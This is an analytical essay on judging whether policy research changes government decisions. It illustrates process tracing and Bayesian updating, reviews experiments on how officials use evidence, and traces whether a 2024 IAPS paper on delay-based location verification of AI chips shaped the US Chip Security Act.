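Process tracing is a stricter method. The evaluator takes a single case, works out what evidence each explanation of the decision predicts, and looks especially for evidence that only one of them predicts.

A claim of influence has to pass what political scientists call a hoop test, a check on something that must be true if the claim is true. If a paper changed a clause, its argument must have reached the drafters before they settled the clause. Suppose somebody claimed that the taskforce's crisis-planning paper shaped the British government's five AI scenarios. The government published the scenarios two months before the paper appeared, so the claim fails unless officials had seen a draft. Passing the test proves little, however, because a group can email its paper to every official in a department.

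A smoking gun is evidence that nearly proves a claim because it would be very surprising if the claim were false. One example would be a note in which a drafter wrote at the time, "We had decided against this, but the attached paper changed our minds." Another would be an FTC memo in which the agency credited the complaint about OpenAI. Such documents rarely become public, so failing to find one only slightly weakens a claim.

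Bayes' rule turns this reasoning into arithmetic. Let H be the claim that the outcome depended on the paper, and E a piece of evidence. Then

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H) is how probable the claim seemed before the evidence, and P(H given E) is how probable it should seem afterwards. The most important factor is how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it's false.

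In an invented example, a ministry's draft rule requires AI companies to report incidents only after they cause harm. A taskforce publishes a paper arguing that companies should report stolen weights within three days, even if no harm has occurred, and the final rule includes such a clause. Several other groups care about the subject and the ministry has its own security staff, so the evaluator starts by estimating a 10 percent chance that the clause depended on the paper.

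| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the clause depended on the paper | Chance if it didn't | Belief before | Belief if found | Belief if the evaluator looks and it isn't there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drafter had the paper before writing the clause | 95% | 40% | 10% | 21% | 1% |
| The drafter's note from that week gives the paper as the reason | 30% | 1% | 21% | 89% | 16% |

The calculation for the first row is 0.95 × 0.10 ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.90), which is 0.095 ÷ 0.455, or about 21 percent. The second row starts from that 21 percent, and its probabilities must be conditional on the drafter already having the paper.

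If the drafter never had the paper, the claim that it changed the decision is almost certainly false, but showing that the drafter had it only doubles a low probability. Finding the note raises the probability from 21 to 89 percent, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 16 percent.

These inputs are judgements, and the result can be sensitive to them. Officials sometimes cite a respectable paper for something they had already decided. If that raises the chance of finding such a note when the paper had no real influence from 1 percent to 5, the final figure drops from 89 percent to 61. With that chance left at 1 percent, a sceptic who started at 2 percent instead of 10 would end at 59 percent. Writing the numbers down at least lets two people see whether they disagree about the ministry, the note or how likely the paper was to have influence in the first place.

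Even perfect evidence may not show how much each paper contributed to a decision. Suppose two groups send a ministry the same argument, and either paper would have been enough to persuade it to add a clause. Neither paper made a difference on its own, since the ministry would have added the clause without it, but the clause would not exist if both groups had stayed silent. Evaluators can assess the papers' combined effect, but then neither group gets a figure of its own.

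### Do officials act on research at all?

When there are hundreds of similar governments, researchers can directly estimate what officials would have done without the information in a paper. They give the information to a random selection of officials and compare their decisions with those of the rest.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with Brazilian mayors. At a convention for new municipal administrations, the researchers invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter explained the letters and described studies showing that they make people more likely to pay. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. The researchers surveyed municipal officials 15 to 24 months later and found that 32 percent of municipalities in the control group used such letters, and that attending the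 session had increased the chance of using them by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all the invited mayors, whether or not they came, the increase would be about 4 points.

This is unusually good evidence that research can change what governments do, but it doesn't show that the studies themselves persuaded the mayors. Some may just have learned that reminder letters exist, and a recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but they point out that a third of the control group already used the letters, so these were hardly unknown, and that the session had no effect on another common tax policy.

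In their other experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities first estimated how much an early childhood programme would help children in their own area. The researchers then offered them the result of a real study in exchange for tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, and they gave more weight to larger studies. About a quarter didn't change their estimates.

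Cities in the United States look less responsive. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that tests small changes in government letters and emails. The cities later used the tested version after only 27 percent of the trials, even though city staff had helped design the new messages, the messages cost little, and the evidence came from the city's own residents.

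The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted the new version. They adopted it after 30 percent of trials with a statistically significant benefit and after 25 percent of trials in which the estimated effect was negative. Whether the city had already been sending a message of that kind mattered much more. Cities kept the improved version in 14 of 21 cases (67 percent) when they had, but in only 6 of 52 (12 percent) when the message was new. The academics and specialists whom DellaVigna and colleagues had asked for predictions expected a gap of only 11 percentage points.

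Forgetting doesn't seem to explain this, as city staff who said they remembered the results were right in 14 of 15 cases. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia. It is easy to change the wording of a letter that already goes out every month, but someone has to take on the work of sending a new one. When the researchers asked city employees what would help, the employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

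In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied how officials interpret results. They ran their experiment with government officials, aid staff and researchers, mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants estimated how likely each possible effect of a development programme was, then estimated again after seeing new results. Vivalt and Coville varied the size of the reported effect and its confidence interval, the range that shows how precise an estimate is.

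Participants changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad news, and they paid too little attention to the intervals. Together, these errors could lead someone to expect an effect nearly 10 percent larger than Bayes' rule would justify, with a range of uncertainty 31 percent too narrow. Researchers made the same errors to a similar degree. People did better when they saw the sample size instead of the interval.

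Officials may also care who is speaking and where the evidence comes from. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers to choose between hypothetical programmes to raise enrolment. The policymakers would accept an effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred studies from places like their own, but didn't favour experiments over observational studies. Neither study observed actual policy decisions. The preference for local evidence may also depend on the setting, since the Brazilian officials gave no extra weight to studies from poorer countries.

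### From reminder letters to frontier AI

Reminder letters are cheap and easy to reverse, and several trials show that they work. No one can run a trial of a licensing system for frontier AI, and experts disagree about the dangers it is meant to prevent. Companies also spend millions opposing rules they dislike, while hardly anyone lobbies against reminder letters. A Brazilian mayor can usually adopt the letters without anyone else's approval, but an AI law needs a legislative majority. The 10-point increase is therefore not a usable estimate of what a taskforce paper will achieve, and I expect the real figure to be lower for most proposals.

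The finding about inertia probably carries over better. It suggests that a proposal is more likely to be adopted if officials can add it to something that already exists. The taskforce's internal audit paper took this approach by addressing a gap in a commitment that companies already had under the EU Code. Governments sometimes build new institutions quickly, as Britain did with its Frontier AI Taskforce. But that body had the support of senior ministers, which fits what the city employees said about leaders making something a priority.

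The errors in reading results matter too, because estimates of AI risk are so uncertain. An official who ignores the uncertainty will treat a figure like GovAI's estimate of the yearly risk of bioterrorism as a measurement. Telling the official that eleven reviewers gave their own estimates might work better than printing a range, if the result about sample sizes holds for forecasts. It's less clear how the preference for good news would affect how officials read AI research, because good news in the experiment meant that a programme worked better than expected, while much AI research reports that a danger is greater than expected.

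Taskforces could run a small experiment. American state legislatures considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2026, many of them similar. A group could send a one-page brief on incident reporting to a random half of the legislators sponsoring such bills, then compare the later amendments. Sponsors talk to each other, which would make the comparison less reliable, and the sample would be far smaller than the 1,818 Brazilian municipalities. The group might have to settle for measuring whether offices replied or asked for a call. It would still learn more than it could from a list of meetings, because it could see how many offices get in touch without being sent the brief.

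### Influence and value

IIED, a London research institute that works on environment and development, distinguishes between the quality of a research group's information, its influence on policy choices, and the effect of those policies on people's lives. A group can do well on one and badly on the others.

Wrong analysis can be very influential. Weiss warned that invalid generalisations spread among officials along with sound ones, and that striking findings get more attention than important ones. The American cities adopted new messages almost as often after a discouraging trial as after a successful one, so adoption was weak evidence of quality. If a legislature copied a miscalculated threshold from a taskforce paper, the paper would pass every test of influence despite having made the law worse.

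Sound analysis can also change a decision without leaving a public record. Suppose a ministry plans to make AI companies report every attempt to misuse a model. A taskforce shows at a private briefing that this would overwhelm the regulator with millions of trivial reports, and the ministry drops the idea before publishing a draft. An evaluator then has no rule to compare with the taskforce's paper and no official document that might cite it. The official may remember the conversation, but the evaluator would need to know about the abandoned plan to ask about it. Where drafts are public, as with the EU Code, an evaluator can at least look for clauses that were later removed.

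Funders can make this worse by rewarding groups whose recommendations visibly match new rules. The easiest way to get a match is to recommend what officials already intend to do, but that advice also changes the least. To guard against this, a group can write down what it believes officials currently plan, and what it expects them to do without its advice, before it sends out a paper. This takes an hour and gives a later evaluator a dated guess that nobody could have adjusted to fit the result.

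## Did research on locating AI chips shape the Chip Security Act?

The Chip Security Act is an American bill meant to stop smugglers from moving advanced AI chips to China and other restricted countries. Exporters would need some way to show that a chip sold abroad hasn't been diverted. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described an inexpensive way to do this in 2024, and a House draft of July 2025 named the same technique. Their work came first, so it could have influenced the draft, but the timing also fits other explanations. That makes the case suitable for process tracing.

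### Where the paper came from

Brass and Aarne made their proposal in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group that works on AI and national security. The United States had restricted exports of the most capable AI chips since 2022, but its officials had no reliable way to find out where a chip was after the sale. Brass and Aarne asked whether the chip itself could be used to determine its location.

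The paper seems to be ordinary staff research rather than the product of a fellowship. The *Compute Policy* page on IAPS's website listed Brass as a researcher and Aarne as a consultant. IAPS runs a fellowship, but the paper doesn't mention it or any client who commissioned the work.

The paper doesn't mention a formal review either. The authors thank nine people for discussion and input, including Erich Grunewald, a colleague at IAPS, and Tim Fist, who later worked at the Institute for Progress (IFP). Both men later explained location checks to journalists covering the bill. Congressional staff could easily have learned the idea from one of them without reading the paper, so the paper's own influence is hard to isolate.

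### How a delay limits the distance

Brass and Aarne compared three ways to locate a chip.

| Method | How it works | Precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | The chip works out its position from satellite signals and reports it | About 3–100 m | Equipment to fake the signal costs about $200, and the real signal may not reach into a data centre |
| Nearby networks | The chip reports its internet address, or the wifi networks and phone masts around it | About 50–500 m | Cheap to fool, and usually needs an antenna |
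| Delay | A server times how long the chip takes to answer | About 10–1,000 km | Imprecise, and needs a network of trusted servers |

They preferred the delay method despite its poor precision, because it is the hardest to cheat. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a signal. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the server can verify which chip answered. The server measures the time between signal and reply.

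Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. The greatest possible distance in kilometres is therefore

D = 200 × T

where T is the one-way time in milliseconds, or half the round trip. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, T is 5 and the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. It may be much closer, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. But it can't be further away, unless part of the reply travelled by something faster than fibre.

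A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away. The paper gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul. A smuggler can always delay a chip's replies, but this only stops the regulator from clearing the chip. The regulator can set a maximum reply time and investigate the chips that exceed it.

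In the paper's main example, a company in Tokyo buys a chip, and a server in Osaka measures a one-way signal time of 4.665 milliseconds. The chip is within 933 km of Osaka, so it isn't in China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance to 4,848 km. Officials can then no longer rule out China and have a reason to ask where the chip is, though the measurement doesn't prove it is there.

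Near a border, the round-trip time must be very short. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a server in Gdansk could rule out a chip being in Kaliningrad only if the signal's round trip to the chip took less than one millisecond.

### How a smuggler could cheat

Radio and laser links can carry a signal at close to 300,000 km a second. A cautious regulator could use that figure instead, since no signal can travel faster. But the limit for the Tokyo chip would then grow to about 1,400 km, far enough to reach part of north-eastern China. Brass and Aarne expected that this stricter rule would often, perhaps more than half the time, fail to clear chips that were where they should be.

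They also worried that a smuggler could lease dark fibre, private cable that avoids the delays of the public internet. This would give the smuggler no advantage against the plain formula, which already assumes that signals travel in a straight line at the speed of light in fibre, 200 km a millisecond. Dark fibre would help against more elaborate systems that estimate a chip's distance from typical internet delays, which are longer.

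Theft of the secret key looks more dangerous, because anyone who extracts it could use a machine near the landmark to answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel suggest recognising each chip by small physical differences instead of a key. Their method identified up to 100 percent of chips correctly, though only in small tests.

Brass and Aarne accepted that a determined government could defeat their system, but compared it to a spam filter, which is useful although it misses the cleverest messages. They estimated that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, with a few dozen landmarks at most. That now looks too low. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5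 million a year. Renting existing cloud servers might reduce the cost.

### What was new in 2024

Computer scientists had used delays to locate machines on the internet since the early 2000s, and some had adapted the method to check where cloud companies store customers' data. In 2023 two other researchers, Shavit and Baker, had proposed a central register of AI chips. Aarne had discussed location verification in January 2024, in a report with Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security.

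The paper's main contribution was to bring this together for AI chips, with a comparison of methods, a worked example and a rough cost estimate. Brass and Aarne also distinguished tracking any chip anywhere in the world, which was still difficult, from showing that a chip was outside a restricted country, which was much easier. They thought the ability to show this was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

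At least one later document, an unsigned memo also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds directly on Brass and Aarne's work. It cites a report of 11 December 2024, so it must have been written after that. The memo draws on interviews with seven professors and turns the idea into a seven-step procedure, in which each landmark would take about 20 measurements and use the fastest. It cites tests in which locating a machine to within about 100 km took 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States, far more than Brass and Aarne's few dozen for a simpler task.

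A memo like this could well have served as a briefing for officials, but it names no recipient. It shows that specialists were using the paper by around early 2025, but it doesn't show that anyone in Congress was.

### From DeepSeek to the bills of May 2025

On 16 April 2025 the House committee on competition with China published a report on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, and demanded answers from the chip maker Nvidia (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). Less than three weeks later Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois, told journalists he was planning a bill that would make regulators write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up.

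Reuters broke that story on 5 May in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), which described the delay method without attributing it to anyone. The article quoted Fist, who argued that even a rough location would help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, to separate exported chips that smugglers had very probably not touched from those worth investigating.

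Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill on 8 May, according to Congress.wiki. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version on 15 May with Foster and six others from both parties. Both bills required location verification on exported chips but left the method open. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) pointed this out on 19 May and explained that some experts favoured timing the replies. It also mentioned a report from earlier that year, co-written by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, that argued for something similar.

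### Two years in Congress

The delay method entered the text that summer. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, proposed replacing the whole House bill and listed "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server as one acceptable mechanism. A ping is a short signal sent to measure how quickly a machine responds.

Eight days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended that agencies "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. Huizenga had introduced his bill two months earlier, so the plan can't have been the source of the House wording. He still used the plan to support the bill, which is close to symbolic use. According to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, he said the bill "directly supports"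 the plan's recommendation.

Huizenga also drafted an amendment to attach his bill to the 2025 defence bill, but the Act did not become law that year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. The Ripon Advance gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Either way, the bill seems to have met no serious opposition in committee. In June Huizenga offered a longer version as an amendment to the next defence bill, and by mid-July Senate leaders planned to include the Act in the Senate's defence bill.

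By early December 2026 House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the Act into the final defence bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker to consent, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her unnamed sources said the text had changed very little in these talks, but Congress hadn't yet released it. The Act was very likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

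### The paper's design and the bill's text

The most detailed text to compare with the paper is Huizenga's version of 28 June 2026, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The final wording may differ.

| Subject | Brass and Aarne, 2024 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a check must show | That the chip isn't in a restricted country | Whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern |
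| Method | Timed replies to landmark servers | The Commerce Department decides; on-site audits, companies' attestations and pings all qualify |
| Changes to the chip | Software or firmware, probably no new hardware | No instruction to require physical changes for location checks |
| Register of chips | Recommended, with credit to earlier researchers | Commerce may keep a record of each chip's location and user |
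| Chips in the wrong place | Regulators might one day slow them or shut them down remotely | No instruction to require a kill switch |

The amendments moved the bill towards the paper by naming its delay method, but away from it by making location verification optional. The bills of May 2025 didn't name the method, but they required some form of location verification for every covered chip. Under the text of June 2026, an exporter could comply through audits instead, without equipping any chip to answer a ping.

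The deadlines also became longer. The bills of May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement. The later text starts with a study, gives the department 210 days to report on it and allows a year for the final rule. It also lets the department waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and certain other conditions apply. It drops two subjects for later study, which were checking what work a chip is doing and altering chips that smugglers have obtained. It also omits Foster's idea of stopping unlicensed chips from starting up.

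The bill's wording is only weak evidence that the paper influenced it. "Landmark" appears in both, but it was a standard term in computer science long before 2024. Brass and Aarne call their method "delay-based", not "ping-based", so if the drafters took it from them, someone changed the name. The bill doesn't seem to have copied any distinctive mistake or unusual number from the paper.

### What else could explain the bill?

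The sponsors presented the bill as a response to continuing reports of chips being smuggled into China (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling*, 2025). The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled chips there in 2024, though its range ran from tens of thousands to a million. Such reports explain well why Congress wanted to act, but not why anyone chose to locate chips by timing their replies.

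The committee's work on DeepSeek helps to explain the date. In a release reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the same committee said the bill responds to concerns in the DeepSeek report. The committee vote in 2026 came a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job for 11 days in a scandal over his links to a former executive of a Singapore customer that already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the affair strengthened the push for controls in the defence bill. The paper was available in both 2025 and 2026, so it can't explain why the Act failed to pass in the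 first year and nearly passed in the second.

Campaign groups publicly supported the bill, but mostly after its sponsors had introduced it. FDD Action (2026) endorsed it the day before the committee vote. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites the AI Action Plan, so the group wrote or at least updated the page after the July draft. It may have copied the term "ping-based location verification" from the bill, so the shared term doesn't show that the group supplied the wording. The page also can't show whether the group gave private advice before July.

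ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicted that location verification would be the main way to comply with the bill, even though the bill would allow inspections. GeoComply sells location checks, so it stood to gain if that happened. The bill already had 42 sponsors when the report came out, so the report can't have been the source of the bill. The report might still affect the rule that the Commerce Department writes.

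Foster may not have needed a paper to know that the method was possible. He is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, and he told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology. Two unnamed people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google was also tracking the location of its own AI chips in its data centres. News reports presented Nvidia's tracking software as a response to political pressure in December 2026, far too late for it to have inspired the bill.

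The other research is the most serious rival explanation, because it can also explain the choice of method. In December 2024, Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri published a primer on technology for securing the chip supply chain, and Schmidt's report followed. A drafter could have taken the idea from either. The authors' work also overlapped so much that it may not be meaningful to ask which report made the difference. Fist wrote with Aarne, commented on Aarne's paper, and then spoke to Reuters ten days before the House bill appeared.

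### Direct evidence

In these articles and releases, the sponsors do not name the paper or its authors. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, called location verification "one creative solution we should explore". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the China committee, said that the technology already existed. Both remarks are consistent with the paper's main finding, but they would be equally consistent with a briefing from any engineer. Foster told Reuters that "we've gotten enough input" to discuss details with chip companies, but did not say who had provided it.

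A later version of IAPS's web page on its research into chips and computing power lists the paper first among its featured work and describes the design as able to work on existing chips, but doesn't mention the Chip Security Act. The omission is weak evidence that IAPS didn't play a large role. A group that had supplied a clause in a major bill would have good reason to tell its donors, but staff who advise Congress in private often promise not to talk about it.

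### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry bodies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, according to Transformer. The June 2026 text requires a study of feasible mechanisms before the rule, though not before the law, a step that the July 2025 draft lacked. It also requires the Commerce Department to consult chip companies. On this point the amended bill is closer to the industry's letter than to the IAPS paper, though a cautious committee might have added a study without the letter.

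The industry's main technical objection concerned feasibility. Critics of the 180-day deadline argued that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's own documents show the necessary key is already built into its chips. IAPS suggested that the whole system might take as little as six months. Researchers had also demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips using rented Google servers, so the claim that it couldn't work was weak by 2025. But the demonstration didn't show that the method would work for hundreds of thousands of chips with uncooperative owners.

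Nvidia's position on tracking its chips changed considerably. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the company had publicly claimed it couldn't track its products after selling them. Around that time, Nvidia acknowledged that a system for sending limited location data was technically possible. In December 2026, days before the final agreement on the defence bill, it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for American government audits. The announcement weakens the industry's earlier argument that tracking might be infeasible, but it doesn't vindicate Brass and Aarne's design, since Nvidia's software may work differently.

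Winning foreign buyers' trust is a harder problem. Critics compared the proposal to the Clipper chip, a 1990s plan to give the American government access to encrypted messages. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia replied that they contained no kill switches or back doors. Supporters of the bill correctly answer that a timed reply reveals nothing about what a customer is computing, but a foreign government may still dislike buying chips that report to American servers, and it could buy from Huawei instead. Supporters also hope that better checks would let Washington approve more exports. Under the June 2026 text, the Commerce Department would recommend where it could relax its controls.

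Location checks can't stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay legally in Malaysia, because the chips are where they should be. The AI Overwatch Act, which leaders agreed to put in the same defence bill, deals with some of this remote use. BIS also needs people to follow up suspicious readings. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require ten extra employees and cost $12 million up to 2031. It also estimates that very few additional people would face penalties, a small number for a bill aimed at a trade in perhaps 100,000 chips a year. That estimate wouldn't capture deterrence, which may account for most of the bill's benefit.

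### How much did the paper contribute?

The answer depends on which part of the bill one has in mind.

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The paper helped specialists argue that location checks were practical | Well supported | A later memo builds on it, and people it thanks made the case in public |
| The House text names ping-based checks because of the paper | Possible, but unproven | The method matches and the dates fit, but other reports offered much the same idea |
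| The method would be missing from the bill without the paper | Unlikely | Aarne's earlier report, the December 2024 primer and Foster's own knowledge were all available |
| Congress acted against chip smuggling because of the paper | Very unlikely | The sponsors point to smuggling and DeepSeek |

The paper most likely made a modest conceptual contribution by helping to turn a known computer science technique into something policy specialists could recommend with a rough cost estimate. The wider group of researchers around it has a stronger claim to have shaped the Act than the paper alone. If nobody had written about locating AI chips before 2025, Congress might still have passed a bill against smuggling, but that bill could easily have relied on inspections and paperwork.

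The best evidence for raising this estimate would be a message from June or July 2025 in which a drafter gives the paper as the reason for adding the ping option. It would also help if a staff member named the paper without prompting, or if a sponsor had asked a witness about it at a hearing. If the unsigned memo was written for Foster's or Huizenga's office before the July draft, the link from the paper to the bill would be nearly complete, because the memo says that it builds on Brass and Aarne.

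Other discoveries would lower the estimate, such as notes on timed replies from before 2024 in Foster's office, or evidence that the drafters took the phrase "ping-based location verification" from a chip company's engineers. In either case, the paper would still be a good early account of the idea, but Congress would have got the idea from somebody else.
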